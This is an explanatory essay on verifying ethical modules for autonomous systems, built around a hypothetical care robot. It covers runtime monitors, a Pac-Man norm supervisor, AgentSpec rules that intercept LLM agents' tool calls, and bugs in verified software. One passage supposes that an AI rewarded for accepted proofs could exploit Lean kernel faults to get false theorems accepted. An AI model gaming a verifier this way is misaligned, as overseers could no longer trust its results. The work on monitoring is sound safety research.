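A monitor can check the agent's environment as well as the agent. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) write their assumptions about the environment once and generate from them both the environment model for the AJPF model checker and a monitor that reports when the real environment departs from that model.

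Their first example is a cruise control program. They proved that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it always eventually believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. With no assumptions, the proof took 7,378 states and about 12 minutes. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. This reduced the proof to 2,947 states and about four and a half minutes.

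The second assumption is false in ordinary use. The program accelerates when the driver touches neither pedal, so the car can reach the limit on its own. The shorter proof does not cover this case, but the monitor would report the broken assumption as soon as the car reached the limit.

In another version of the program, the driver can override the car. The property is then false in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from braking. The proof succeeds under the assumption that the driver never does this. In a simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash, and the monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. The error shows that the proof no longer applies, but the monitor does not stop the car.

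For a simulated Mars rover, the model checker ran out of memory without assumptions. With nine assumptions, it finished in 51 seconds after examining 10,438 states. One assumption was that a command to open the rover's camera mast always leads to the belief that the mast is open. When Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail, the monitor did not detect the failure until the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. The monitor reacts only to events, and the missing belief was not an event, so the failure would have gone undetected if the rover had waited. A deadline and a clock would solve this, as they do for N2.

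The monitors averaged about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover, and these times did not increase as the runs got longer.

The proof for the care robot assumed that the nurse answers only after a call. If somebody pressed the answer button by mistake, the module would treat the nurse as already informed and would not call. A monitor could immediately report an answer without a preceding call, but it could not check the assumption that the robot detects every danger, because it receives only what the robot detects.

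In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) recommend that developers who find a violated assumption during testing correct it and repeat the proof. They recommend that a deployed system instead hand control to a human or a failsafe, or reassess whether it is still safe.

Designers can also derive an assumption automatically when part of the system is a neural network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method that first checks that the rest of the system is safe if the network perceives everything correctly. The method then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe, one that rules out no more than necessary. A monitor checks the outputs against this assumption, so designers don't have to verify the network itself.

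### A supervisor for a learned policy

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added a supervisor to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. The agent earns 10 points for each food pellet. After eating a power pellet, it can eat "scared" ghosts for 200 points each. The main norm forbids eating ghosts.

The supervisor receives the state of the game and the possible moves, removes those that break a norm, and passes the rest to the learned policy. The policy picks the move with the highest expected score. Developers can change the norms without retraining the policy.

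The norm refers to eating, but the agent can only go north, south, east or west, or stop, so further rules define which moves count as eating. For example, going north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and at most one cell away from the cell to the north. This rule is deliberately cautious, because the ghost may move away. From the norm and these rules, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic derives that going north is forbidden in that case.

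If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor chooses the "lesser evil". It scores each move by the number of rules the move complies with minus the number it violates, and the policy settles ties. The score has no weights, so other things being equal, a move that breaks one serious norm scores higher than a move that breaks two trivial ones, which makes the method unsuitable for a care robot.

The supervisor also saves a report of each violation. From these reports, the researchers identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, so they added a norm against entering those places when a ghost was near. They ran 100 games for each test. The table gives the results for a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

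| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid the four places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The ban on eating any ghosts reduced the number eaten from 170 to none. The average score fell by 292 points, less than the 340 points the agent had earned from eating 1.7 ghosts per game on average, so it played the rest of the game at least as well as before.

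The evidence for the added norm is much weaker. Neufeld and colleagues report that it eliminated violations, but there had been only one in 100 games. Wins also fell from 94 to 87, although chance could explain both changes.

The supervisor can also miss a violation when the facts change during a move. If Pac-Man eats a power pellet and the blue ghost at the same moment, the ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move, so no rule forbids it.

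Later work changed both the reasoner and the scoring. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor in answer set programming and tested it on 1,000 games. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, added violation counting because the earlier methods could handle only some systems of norms.

### Rules for language-model agents

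An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, for example to run a program or send a payment. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for rules that check such calls before they take effect. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. One of their examples asks the user to confirm any transfer of money to someone outside the family. A rule for the care robot might be:

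```
rule @protect_health_data
trigger notify_nurse
check
  !has_consent
  !serious_risk
enforce
  stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the rule applies only if every condition is true. AgentSpec has no priorities between rules, so the designer has to write N2's precedence over N1 into the conditions, as the line about serious risk does here.

A rule can also respond to a change of state or to the agent finishing its task. Responding to the finish helps with duties, because a rule could add a call to the nurse if the robot is about to finish its round without reporting a serious refusal. Enforcing the ten-minute deadline would require an additional event from a clock.

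Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The first received 750 risky programming instructions and tried to run code in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report over 90%, presumably because they leave out two categories in which the agent wrote code without the requested flaw, which raises the figure to 91%. They inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless.

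The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but it carried out none once rules were enforced. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. For self-driving cars, rules adapted from earlier work prevented violations in all eight scenarios. These are good results for known hazards, but the researchers wrote the code agent's rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested.

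Checking the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the household robot, whose tasks took 9.82 seconds. The response can take much longer, especially if the agent has to wait for a person.

OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, also wrote rules for all three agents. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. The result for the household robot is unclear because the article describes 95.56% both as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped and as precision, the share of alarms that were correct. It gives recall, normally the share of risky cases caught, as 70.96%. The rules may therefore have missed about 4% of the risky cases or about 29%.

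Asked to prevent harmful pouring, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Another rule was meant to stop the robot from heating unsuitable objects but overlooked a kettle filled with wine. A reviewer could find the first mistake by reading the rule, but would have to think of a case like the wine-filled kettle to find the second.

### A learned governor for robot arms

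Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, combine a neural network with an explicit rule. The learned part is DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. It reads a description of the robot arm's task and returns the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The symbolic part is a risk formula and a threshold:

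R = 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − max(*p*, 1 − *p*)) + 0.2 Var(*p*, 1 − *p*)

If R is below the threshold, the arm carries out the task; otherwise it moves to a safe pose. The second term adds risk when the model is uncertain. The third term is the variance of the two probabilities, which is highest when the model is certain, so it partly cancels the second.

R also always rises with *p*, because the first term outweighs any fall in the other two. Comparing R with a threshold therefore gives the same decisions as comparing *p* with a suitably adjusted threshold. The formula contains no norms, so a proof about the symbolic part could show only that the arm acts according to the classifier's output.

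The classifier correctly identified 1,173 acceptable and 866 unsafe descriptions. It flagged 324 acceptable ones and missed 419 unsafe ones, about a third of the unsafe total. A conservative filter would miss fewer hazards and raise more false alarms, so these results don't match Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's description of the governor as conservative. The classifier's loss on validation examples, a measure of error, roughly tripled during training, which suggests that it memorised the training examples.

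The article tests the governor on simulated task descriptions and leaves large-scale trials with real robots to future work. Despite its title, it gives no timings. It also doesn't give the threshold or how often the arm moved to its safe pose.

### What to do when a rule fires

A monitor can run beside the agent if it only logs problems or alerts someone, but to change what the agent does, it must be able to intercept the agent's commands before they take effect, as GRACE's guard does. The designer then has to choose a response for each rule.

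Blocking an action is fast, and the monitor doesn't need to know what the agent should do instead. Blocking suits N1, since nobody is harmed if the robot does not tell a visitor about a patient's medicine. It cannot correct the missed evening call, because there is no action to block. The designer should also check whether a block stops more than the one action. In AgentSpec, `stop` ends the agent's whole task, so one blocked remark could end the medicine round.

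A monitor can instead substitute another action. After the 21:09 report, only a call in the next minute can satisfy N2, so the monitor could make the call itself. In practice it should act sooner, in case the line is busy. The monitor is then making decisions, so the designer has to verify the substitute against every norm. This is easy for a fixed message that contains only approved items. AgentSpec can also prompt the language model for a different action. This is more flexible, but it requires running the model again and checking the new action.

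Asking a person helps with cases that the rules do not settle, but it takes time and attention. In the tests of the code agent, about one alarm in six was for a harmless program. A nurse who received many such questions might start approving them without reading them. The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. The care robot can also disclose information just by asking, because a question about whether it may report a refused blood thinner reveals the refusal.

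The agent can also switch to a safer, more limited mode. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a car whose image classifier alternates between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" when someone pushes a bicycle across the road. If the classifier does not settle on one label in time, the car slows down and prepares to stop.

A limited mode is especially useful when an assumption has failed and the designer no longer knows which actions are safe. The drawback is lost service, and the mode itself has to be safe. For example, a robot arm supporting a patient could cause a fall by moving to its usual safe pose. If the care robot stopped, refused doses would go unreported, so it should ask the nurse to take over the round.

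## Where the implementation departs from the specification

Once the designer has repaired the care robot's pseudocode, a model checker can prove that the module always orders a call when a patient refuses a dose and the harm is marked as serious. Whether a nurse reaches a patient in danger also depends on the other steps between the norm the hospital agreed on and the events on the ward. An error in any of these steps can leave the patient without help even though the proof is valid.

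| Link | Typical symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Norms to formulas | The robot obeys the formula, but the norm's author objects to the result. | The author judges concrete cases before seeing the formula. |
| Formulas to model | The robot's log contains a run that is impossible in the model. | Replay logs through the model, and confirm that a deliberately broken model fails the check. |
| Model to code | The model and the program give different answers to the same input. | Run both on the same inputs and compare the results. |
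| Code to hardware | The program orders a call, but the phone does not ring. | Cut the power, drop messages and repeat them on the real robot. |
| Symbols to the world | The input is "minor", but the patient is in danger. | Compare the inputs with the findings of clinicians who examined the patient. |

Mistranslations of norms occur at the first link. The reversed definition in Bremner and colleagues' manuscript went undetected at the second link because their model left out the distance calculation.

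Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, gives a small example of how code can differ from its model. A Java procedure meant to return its input plus one fails for the largest possible integer. Java stores such an integer in 32 bits, so adding one to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648. Most verification tools can reason about unlimited integers instead, which makes proofs easier but leaves out this case.

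The care robot could fail in the same way. Suppose its clock counts milliseconds in a signed 32-bit integer, and the program checks whether the current time is earlier than the offer time plus five minutes. The clock reaches its limit after just under 25 days. If the robot offers a dose less than five minutes before then, the sum wraps around to a negative number and the check fails immediately. The robot then treats a patient who is still hesitating as having refused, an error that would not occur in a model with unlimited integers.

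Sometimes the proof is about a translation of the code. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined a tool that converts Rust programs into F*, a language for proofs, in 35 phases. Some of the conversions distorted the program's security properties, so a proof about the F* version may not hold for the Rust version that people run.

### What the robot's software labels as serious

Grounding is the link between a symbol in the specification and the data that makes it true. A proof about serious risks holds for whatever the robot's software labels serious. If somebody swapped "minor" and "serious" in the drug table, every proof would still succeed, but the robot would call the nurse about vitamins and ignore blood thinners.

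Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor values into discrete statements, and that a designer must restrict a general term to one interpretation to implement it. Suppose the hospital replaces the drug table with a classifier, a program trained on past cases to estimate the chance of serious harm. Somebody has to choose the chance at which "minor" becomes "serious". With a cut-off of 1%, N2 applies to a patient whose estimate is 1.1% but not to one at 0.9%, although the two are in nearly the same danger.

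Published prototypes provide little evidence about the link between sensor data and the facts a moral module reasons from. Dennis and Fisher found that their case studies either interpreted sensor data in very simple ways or used an "oracle", a stand-in that supplies the facts directly. One of the systems, GenEth, learns from ethicists' judgements how to compare two actions. It scores each action on features such as harm and respect for autonomy, and its verdict may depend on whether the actions' privacy scores differ by more than 2. An error of one point in a score can therefore reverse the verdict, even if GenEth applies its principle perfectly.

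Different norms also need different kinds of evidence. A simulator can predict whether a person will fall into a hole. But N1 depends on how information spreads in a small group, such as a family and its health workers, and Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can show this.

### A worked case: 1,000 patient days

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 patient days, the patient refuses a dose each day and has not consented to disclosure. On 20 of those days, missing the dose risks serious harm. The classifier detects 90% of these risks and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other days.

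| | Robot calls | Robot does not call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No serious risk | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The robot obeys every formula on all 1,000 days. But by the norms the hospital intended, it twice fails to notify the nurse when it should and makes 49 needless disclosures. About 73% of its calls are unnecessary, so nurses may stop hurrying when it calls, which would also put the other 18 patients at risk.

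The designer can lower the cut-off to catch more risks. If this raised detection to 95% and false alarms to 20%, the robot would miss one patient instead of two but make 196 needless disclosures instead of 49. The change is worthwhile only if the hospital considers one missed danger worse than 147 needless disclosures. Letting the classifier output "unknown" does not remove this trade-off, because the robot treats unknown harm as serious.

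The same classifier can perform very differently on another ward. With only 2 serious risks in 1,000 such days, it would still raise about 50 false alarms, and only about one call in 29 would be justified. An average can also hide poor performance for one group of patients. If 5 of the 20 risks concerned people who have difficulty speaking, and both misses were among them, the classifier would have detected every risk for the other patients but only 60% for this group.

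Missed risks are hard to find because they produce no call. A hospital that reviewed all 67 calls would find the 49 false alarms but neither of the two missed risks. If it also reviewed a random 100 of the 933 days without a call, it would have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one missed risk.

Even a complete review would leave the detection rate uncertain. If the classifier detects 18 of 20 risks, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 99%, the classifier would have to detect about 300 risks in a row, which would take around 15,000 such patient days. The hospital can shorten this by testing on past cases with known outcomes, provided those patients resemble the ones on the ward.

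A runtime monitor does not help detect errors in a label if it receives the same label as the module. The hospital needs a separate check, such as a pharmacist's review, as well as the raw data behind each label. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes an "ethical black box" that records a robot's sensor input and internal state, so that investigators can later find out whether the robot misread the patient or misapplied a norm.

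### Bugs in verified software

Studies of verified software show where other parts of the chain fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers reviewed and tested them for more than eight months and found 16 bugs:

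- Eleven were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools. One of these could make the tool accept an incorrect program if the operating system interrupted it.
- Two were in specifications.

They found no mistakes in the verified protocols, although they looked for them specifically and such mistakes are common in unverified systems. The sample is small and the systems were research prototypes, but the result is good evidence that proofs prevent mistakes in the parts of a system they cover.

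Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. One system relied on the network to deliver each message exactly once, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data. Another deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between destroyed the data. A third bug involved memory use, which the proof did not cover. Code generated from a verified program ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

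The care robot has a shim layer too. Its module outputs "notify the nurse", and other code has to place the call and record the answer. If that code loses the instruction, the nurse never hears of the refusal. If a power cut erases the record of the answer, the robot calls again and repeats the disclosure.

The specification bugs are more worrying for a moral module. One system correctly carried out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. They recommend making such changes deliberately. For example, a designer could delete the care robot's limit on disclosure and rerun the proofs. If they all still succeeded, none of the proved properties would require N3.

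Even thoroughly verified software needs tests. According to *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025), the developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, still test unverified configurations, timing, code that the proof assumes is correct, and whether the functions they specified are the ones they intended.

Users of verified software may not know which parts of the code the proofs cover. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their makers had promoted as verified. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in part of the messaging service Signal. For comparison, Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges several bugs over nine years of use in another library, HACL*, which has 135,000 lines of code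 generated from verified source.

### When AI writes the proofs

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (Liang, 2026) describes lean-zip, a file compression library written with the AI system Claude Code in about 660 sessions over two months. The library includes a machine-checked proof that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte returns the original.

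kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had another Claude agent attack the library with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find one in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the library is written, and this error affected every version of Lean. It also found that a file of 156 bytes could crash the part of the library that reads archives, which had no proofs.

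The theorem is also weaker than it looks, because it does not require the compressed version to be smaller. Taken alone, it would be true of a program that left every file unchanged. A moral module's specification can have the same weakness, since a robot can satisfy all its prohibitions by never acting.

Errors in specifications are now a larger obstacle than finding proofs, at least for small programs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three AI systems on CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with human-written formal specifications. They judged 80 of the specifications faulty, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Another 13 problem descriptions had more than one reasonable interpretation. Despite these faults, the best system passed all of CLEVER's stages on 59 problems, compared with one in the original evaluation.

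AI can help find faulty specifications, as it did in that study, but it can also miss them. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes an AI-assisted library of proofs in statistics, reports three false statements that the AI missed despite repeated checks. The agent kept restructuring its failed proofs until a person constructed counterexamples. The article recommends that people review each statement before anyone tries to prove it, and treat repeated failure to prove a statement as a sign that it may be wrong.

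Proofs that are easy to produce can also be too long for anyone to read, so software has to check them. Trail of Bits, a security company, reports in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem has 13 million lines. The company found a bug that made Lean display its "checked" mark beside a bogus proof a few lines long. The bug casts no doubt on the long proof, but it shows that the mark alone does not establish that a proof is valid.

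In July 2026, Lean (2026) also fixed a fault in its kernel, the small program that checks every proof. A malicious program could use it to get any theorem accepted, even a false one. Six days later, Lean (2026) fixed another fault with the same effect. Such faults matter most when whoever writes the proof gains from having it accepted, which could include an AI system rewarded in training for accepted proofs. Lean (2026) lists several independently written kernels that can recheck a proof. Rechecking makes deception harder, but a researcher showed that a single proof could exploit one bug in the official kernel and another in an independent one.

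If proofs took little effort, the hospital could verify the code that places the calls as well as the module, and repeat all the proofs whenever it changes a norm. It could also test many more variants of the specification. None of this would prevent the two missed cases or the 49 needless disclosures, because those errors come from the classifier.

### Can anyone prove something about a physical machine?

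The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that proofs can never guarantee what a running program will do. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes a summary by three of Fetzer's critics, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee a program's performance by mathematical means.
2. This is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but impossible for programs that a machine can execute.
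3. There is therefore little to gain, and much to lose, from trying.

The second step relies on the fact that an algorithm is an abstract object, so claims about it can be proved, whereas a running program causes events in a physical machine, which people can learn about only by observation and never with certainty.

Fetzer was criticizing a view that the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had actually stated, that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be worked out from its text by deduction alone. University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* also quotes a more careful statement by Hoare, that once people have verified the program, the compiler and the hardware, only the reliability of the electronics limits their confidence in the result.

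The three critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, rejected the first step. They considered verification a physical science that aims at accurate predictions. Barwise thought this gave up too much, and classed verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a model of a computer also applies to the real computer, to the extent that the model fits. Nobody can prove the fit, but there can be good evidence for it. The error is to treat the model and the machine as the same thing, which Barwise calls the "Fallacy of Identification".

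Hähnle makes a similar distinction between a "program", which is a mathematical object, and "code", which runs on a machine. On this view, Fetzer is right that nobody can formally verify code but wrong to conclude that nobody can verify programs. Program verification is useful because the tools that turn programs into code rarely introduce errors. Paulson adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. Testing alone is not enough either, because software that usually works can still fail on one rare combination of inputs.

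Fetzer's second step is sound, since no proof rules out a broken wire. His third step does not follow, and Fonseca and colleagues' study, which found no protocol bugs, is evidence against it. But the replies to Fetzer work best for computers, which people design and so understand well. As Hähnle notes, nobody has the blueprint of a biological or social system. A moral module needs a model of the patient as well as of the processor, so Fetzer's objection is stronger against a claim about serious harm than against one about circuits.

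### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Some limits would remain even with perfect hardware and data. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a former villain who has written the control software for a railway switch and hands over its source code. A robot must detain her if some input would make the software send a trolley into a group of workers, and release her otherwise. One choice is clearly right, the robot has all the information and nothing is left to chance, but no algorithm can make the right choice for every program she might have written.

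The argument relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a procedure H always determined this correctly. Someone could then write a program that takes another program's text as input and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H returns yes, the new program runs forever. If H returns no, it stops. When given its own text, the new program therefore stops exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

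Englert and colleagues show that the robot's task stays impossible even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly. This follows from a standard construction in which the switch software simulates another program for as many steps as its input has digits, and endangers the workers only if that program has stopped by then. The software always finishes, but it is dangerous on some input if and only if the other program eventually stops.

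The robot could test one input after another. It would eventually detect any dangerous program, but it would never finish checking a safe one, so an innocent engineer would stay in custody forever.

This result applies to a robot that has to judge every possible program. It does not rule out verifying a particular module, such as the care robot's, which has only 144 input combinations. The railway could also refuse any software that comes without a safety proof, because a machine can always check a finished proof. The railway would then reject some safe programs, and the robot still could not determine whether to release the engineer. Englert and colleagues do not claim that a human guard would do better.

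Other questions can be answered by an algorithm, but it takes too long. If the care robot has to decide which of 30 patients to visit before noon, there are about a billion possible selections. A computer that evaluated a billion per second would take about one second, but for 60 patients it would take more than 36 years. Cleverer methods are faster in many cases, but for the large class of problems called NP-hard, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

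*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), by Jakob Stenseke, applies complexity analysis to moral theories and finds that most of the problems they pose are intractable in general. The difficulty affects establishing the facts as well as planning. The article cites a theorem that even approximating the most probable explanation of the evidence in a network of uncertain facts is NP-hard. A robot trying to work out why a patient is distressed faces a problem of this kind.

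A running module therefore needs bounds, and each has a price:

| Bound | What the module gives up |
|---|---|
| Look only a few seconds or one action ahead | Later effects, such as a rescue that the present move makes impossible |
| Accept a good plan instead of the best one | The guarantee that no better plan exists |
| Stop after two seconds | A judgement on the hardest cases, which get the default response |
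| Write norms in a simpler logic | Norms that the logic cannot express |

The designer should write the search bound into the property. It may be impossible to prove that the robot chooses the least harmful plan, but someone can prove that it chooses the least harmful of the plans it examined.

### Narrowing the gap

In refinement, the designer proves that every run of a more detailed version of a model is also a run of the model, so whatever holds in all runs of the model holds in the detailed version too. One of the three systems in Fonseca and colleagues' study used this method. Refinement can fail to preserve privacy, which depends on what an observer can infer from comparing runs. If the model lets the robot give a reminder at any minute of the hour, code that picks the minute according to the diagnosis is a correct refinement, but it reveals the diagnosis to anyone who knows the pattern.

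The designer can also generate the code from the verified model, which avoids mistakes in copying the model by hand. The generator then needs its own proof or tests, as does any code that connects its output to the phone and the disk.

Conformance tests compare the finished program with the model. For the care robot, there are 144³, or about three million, possible sequences of three inputs, which a computer can run through quickly. These tests would catch the fault with the second refusal if someone had fixed it in the model but not in the code. They should also cover lost messages, repeated messages and power cuts. Much of this testing can be done without a ward. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field tests.

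Every proof should come with a list of its assumptions, each with an owner, a test and a date for its next review. The list should include the exact version of the module and who may change it, because a verified module can be reconfigured for harm, as Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield argued in 2018.

Certification means that an independent body checks a system against regulations. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* warns that current approaches often assume a fixed list of hazards identifiable in advance. This assumption fails for a robot that learns or works in a changing environment. The article divides an autonomous system into three layers that each need their own evidence: quick reactions, rules for normal situations, and principles for situations where the system may have to break a rule.

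It also recommends deriving requirements from the way humans qualify for the same job. A nurse's written exam would be a poor test for software that can memorise the answers, so an examiner should give the robot realistic cases. Examiners assume that humans have common sense, but would have to test a robot for it. The requirements should include a minimum level of service, because an air traffic control system could otherwise prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft.

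The hospital can certify the care robot in stages. Engineers first test the code and the call system in a simulated ward. Next, the robot accompanies the nurses and records the calls it would have made. Clinicians compare these records with their own findings to measure the rates of missed risks and false alarms before anyone relies on the robot. It then works on one ward, with the nurses' usual rounds as a backup, and moves to others only if the rates stay within limits the hospital set in advance. The robot should return to the recording stage if it gets a new classifier or moves to a ward with different patients, even if the verified code has not changed.
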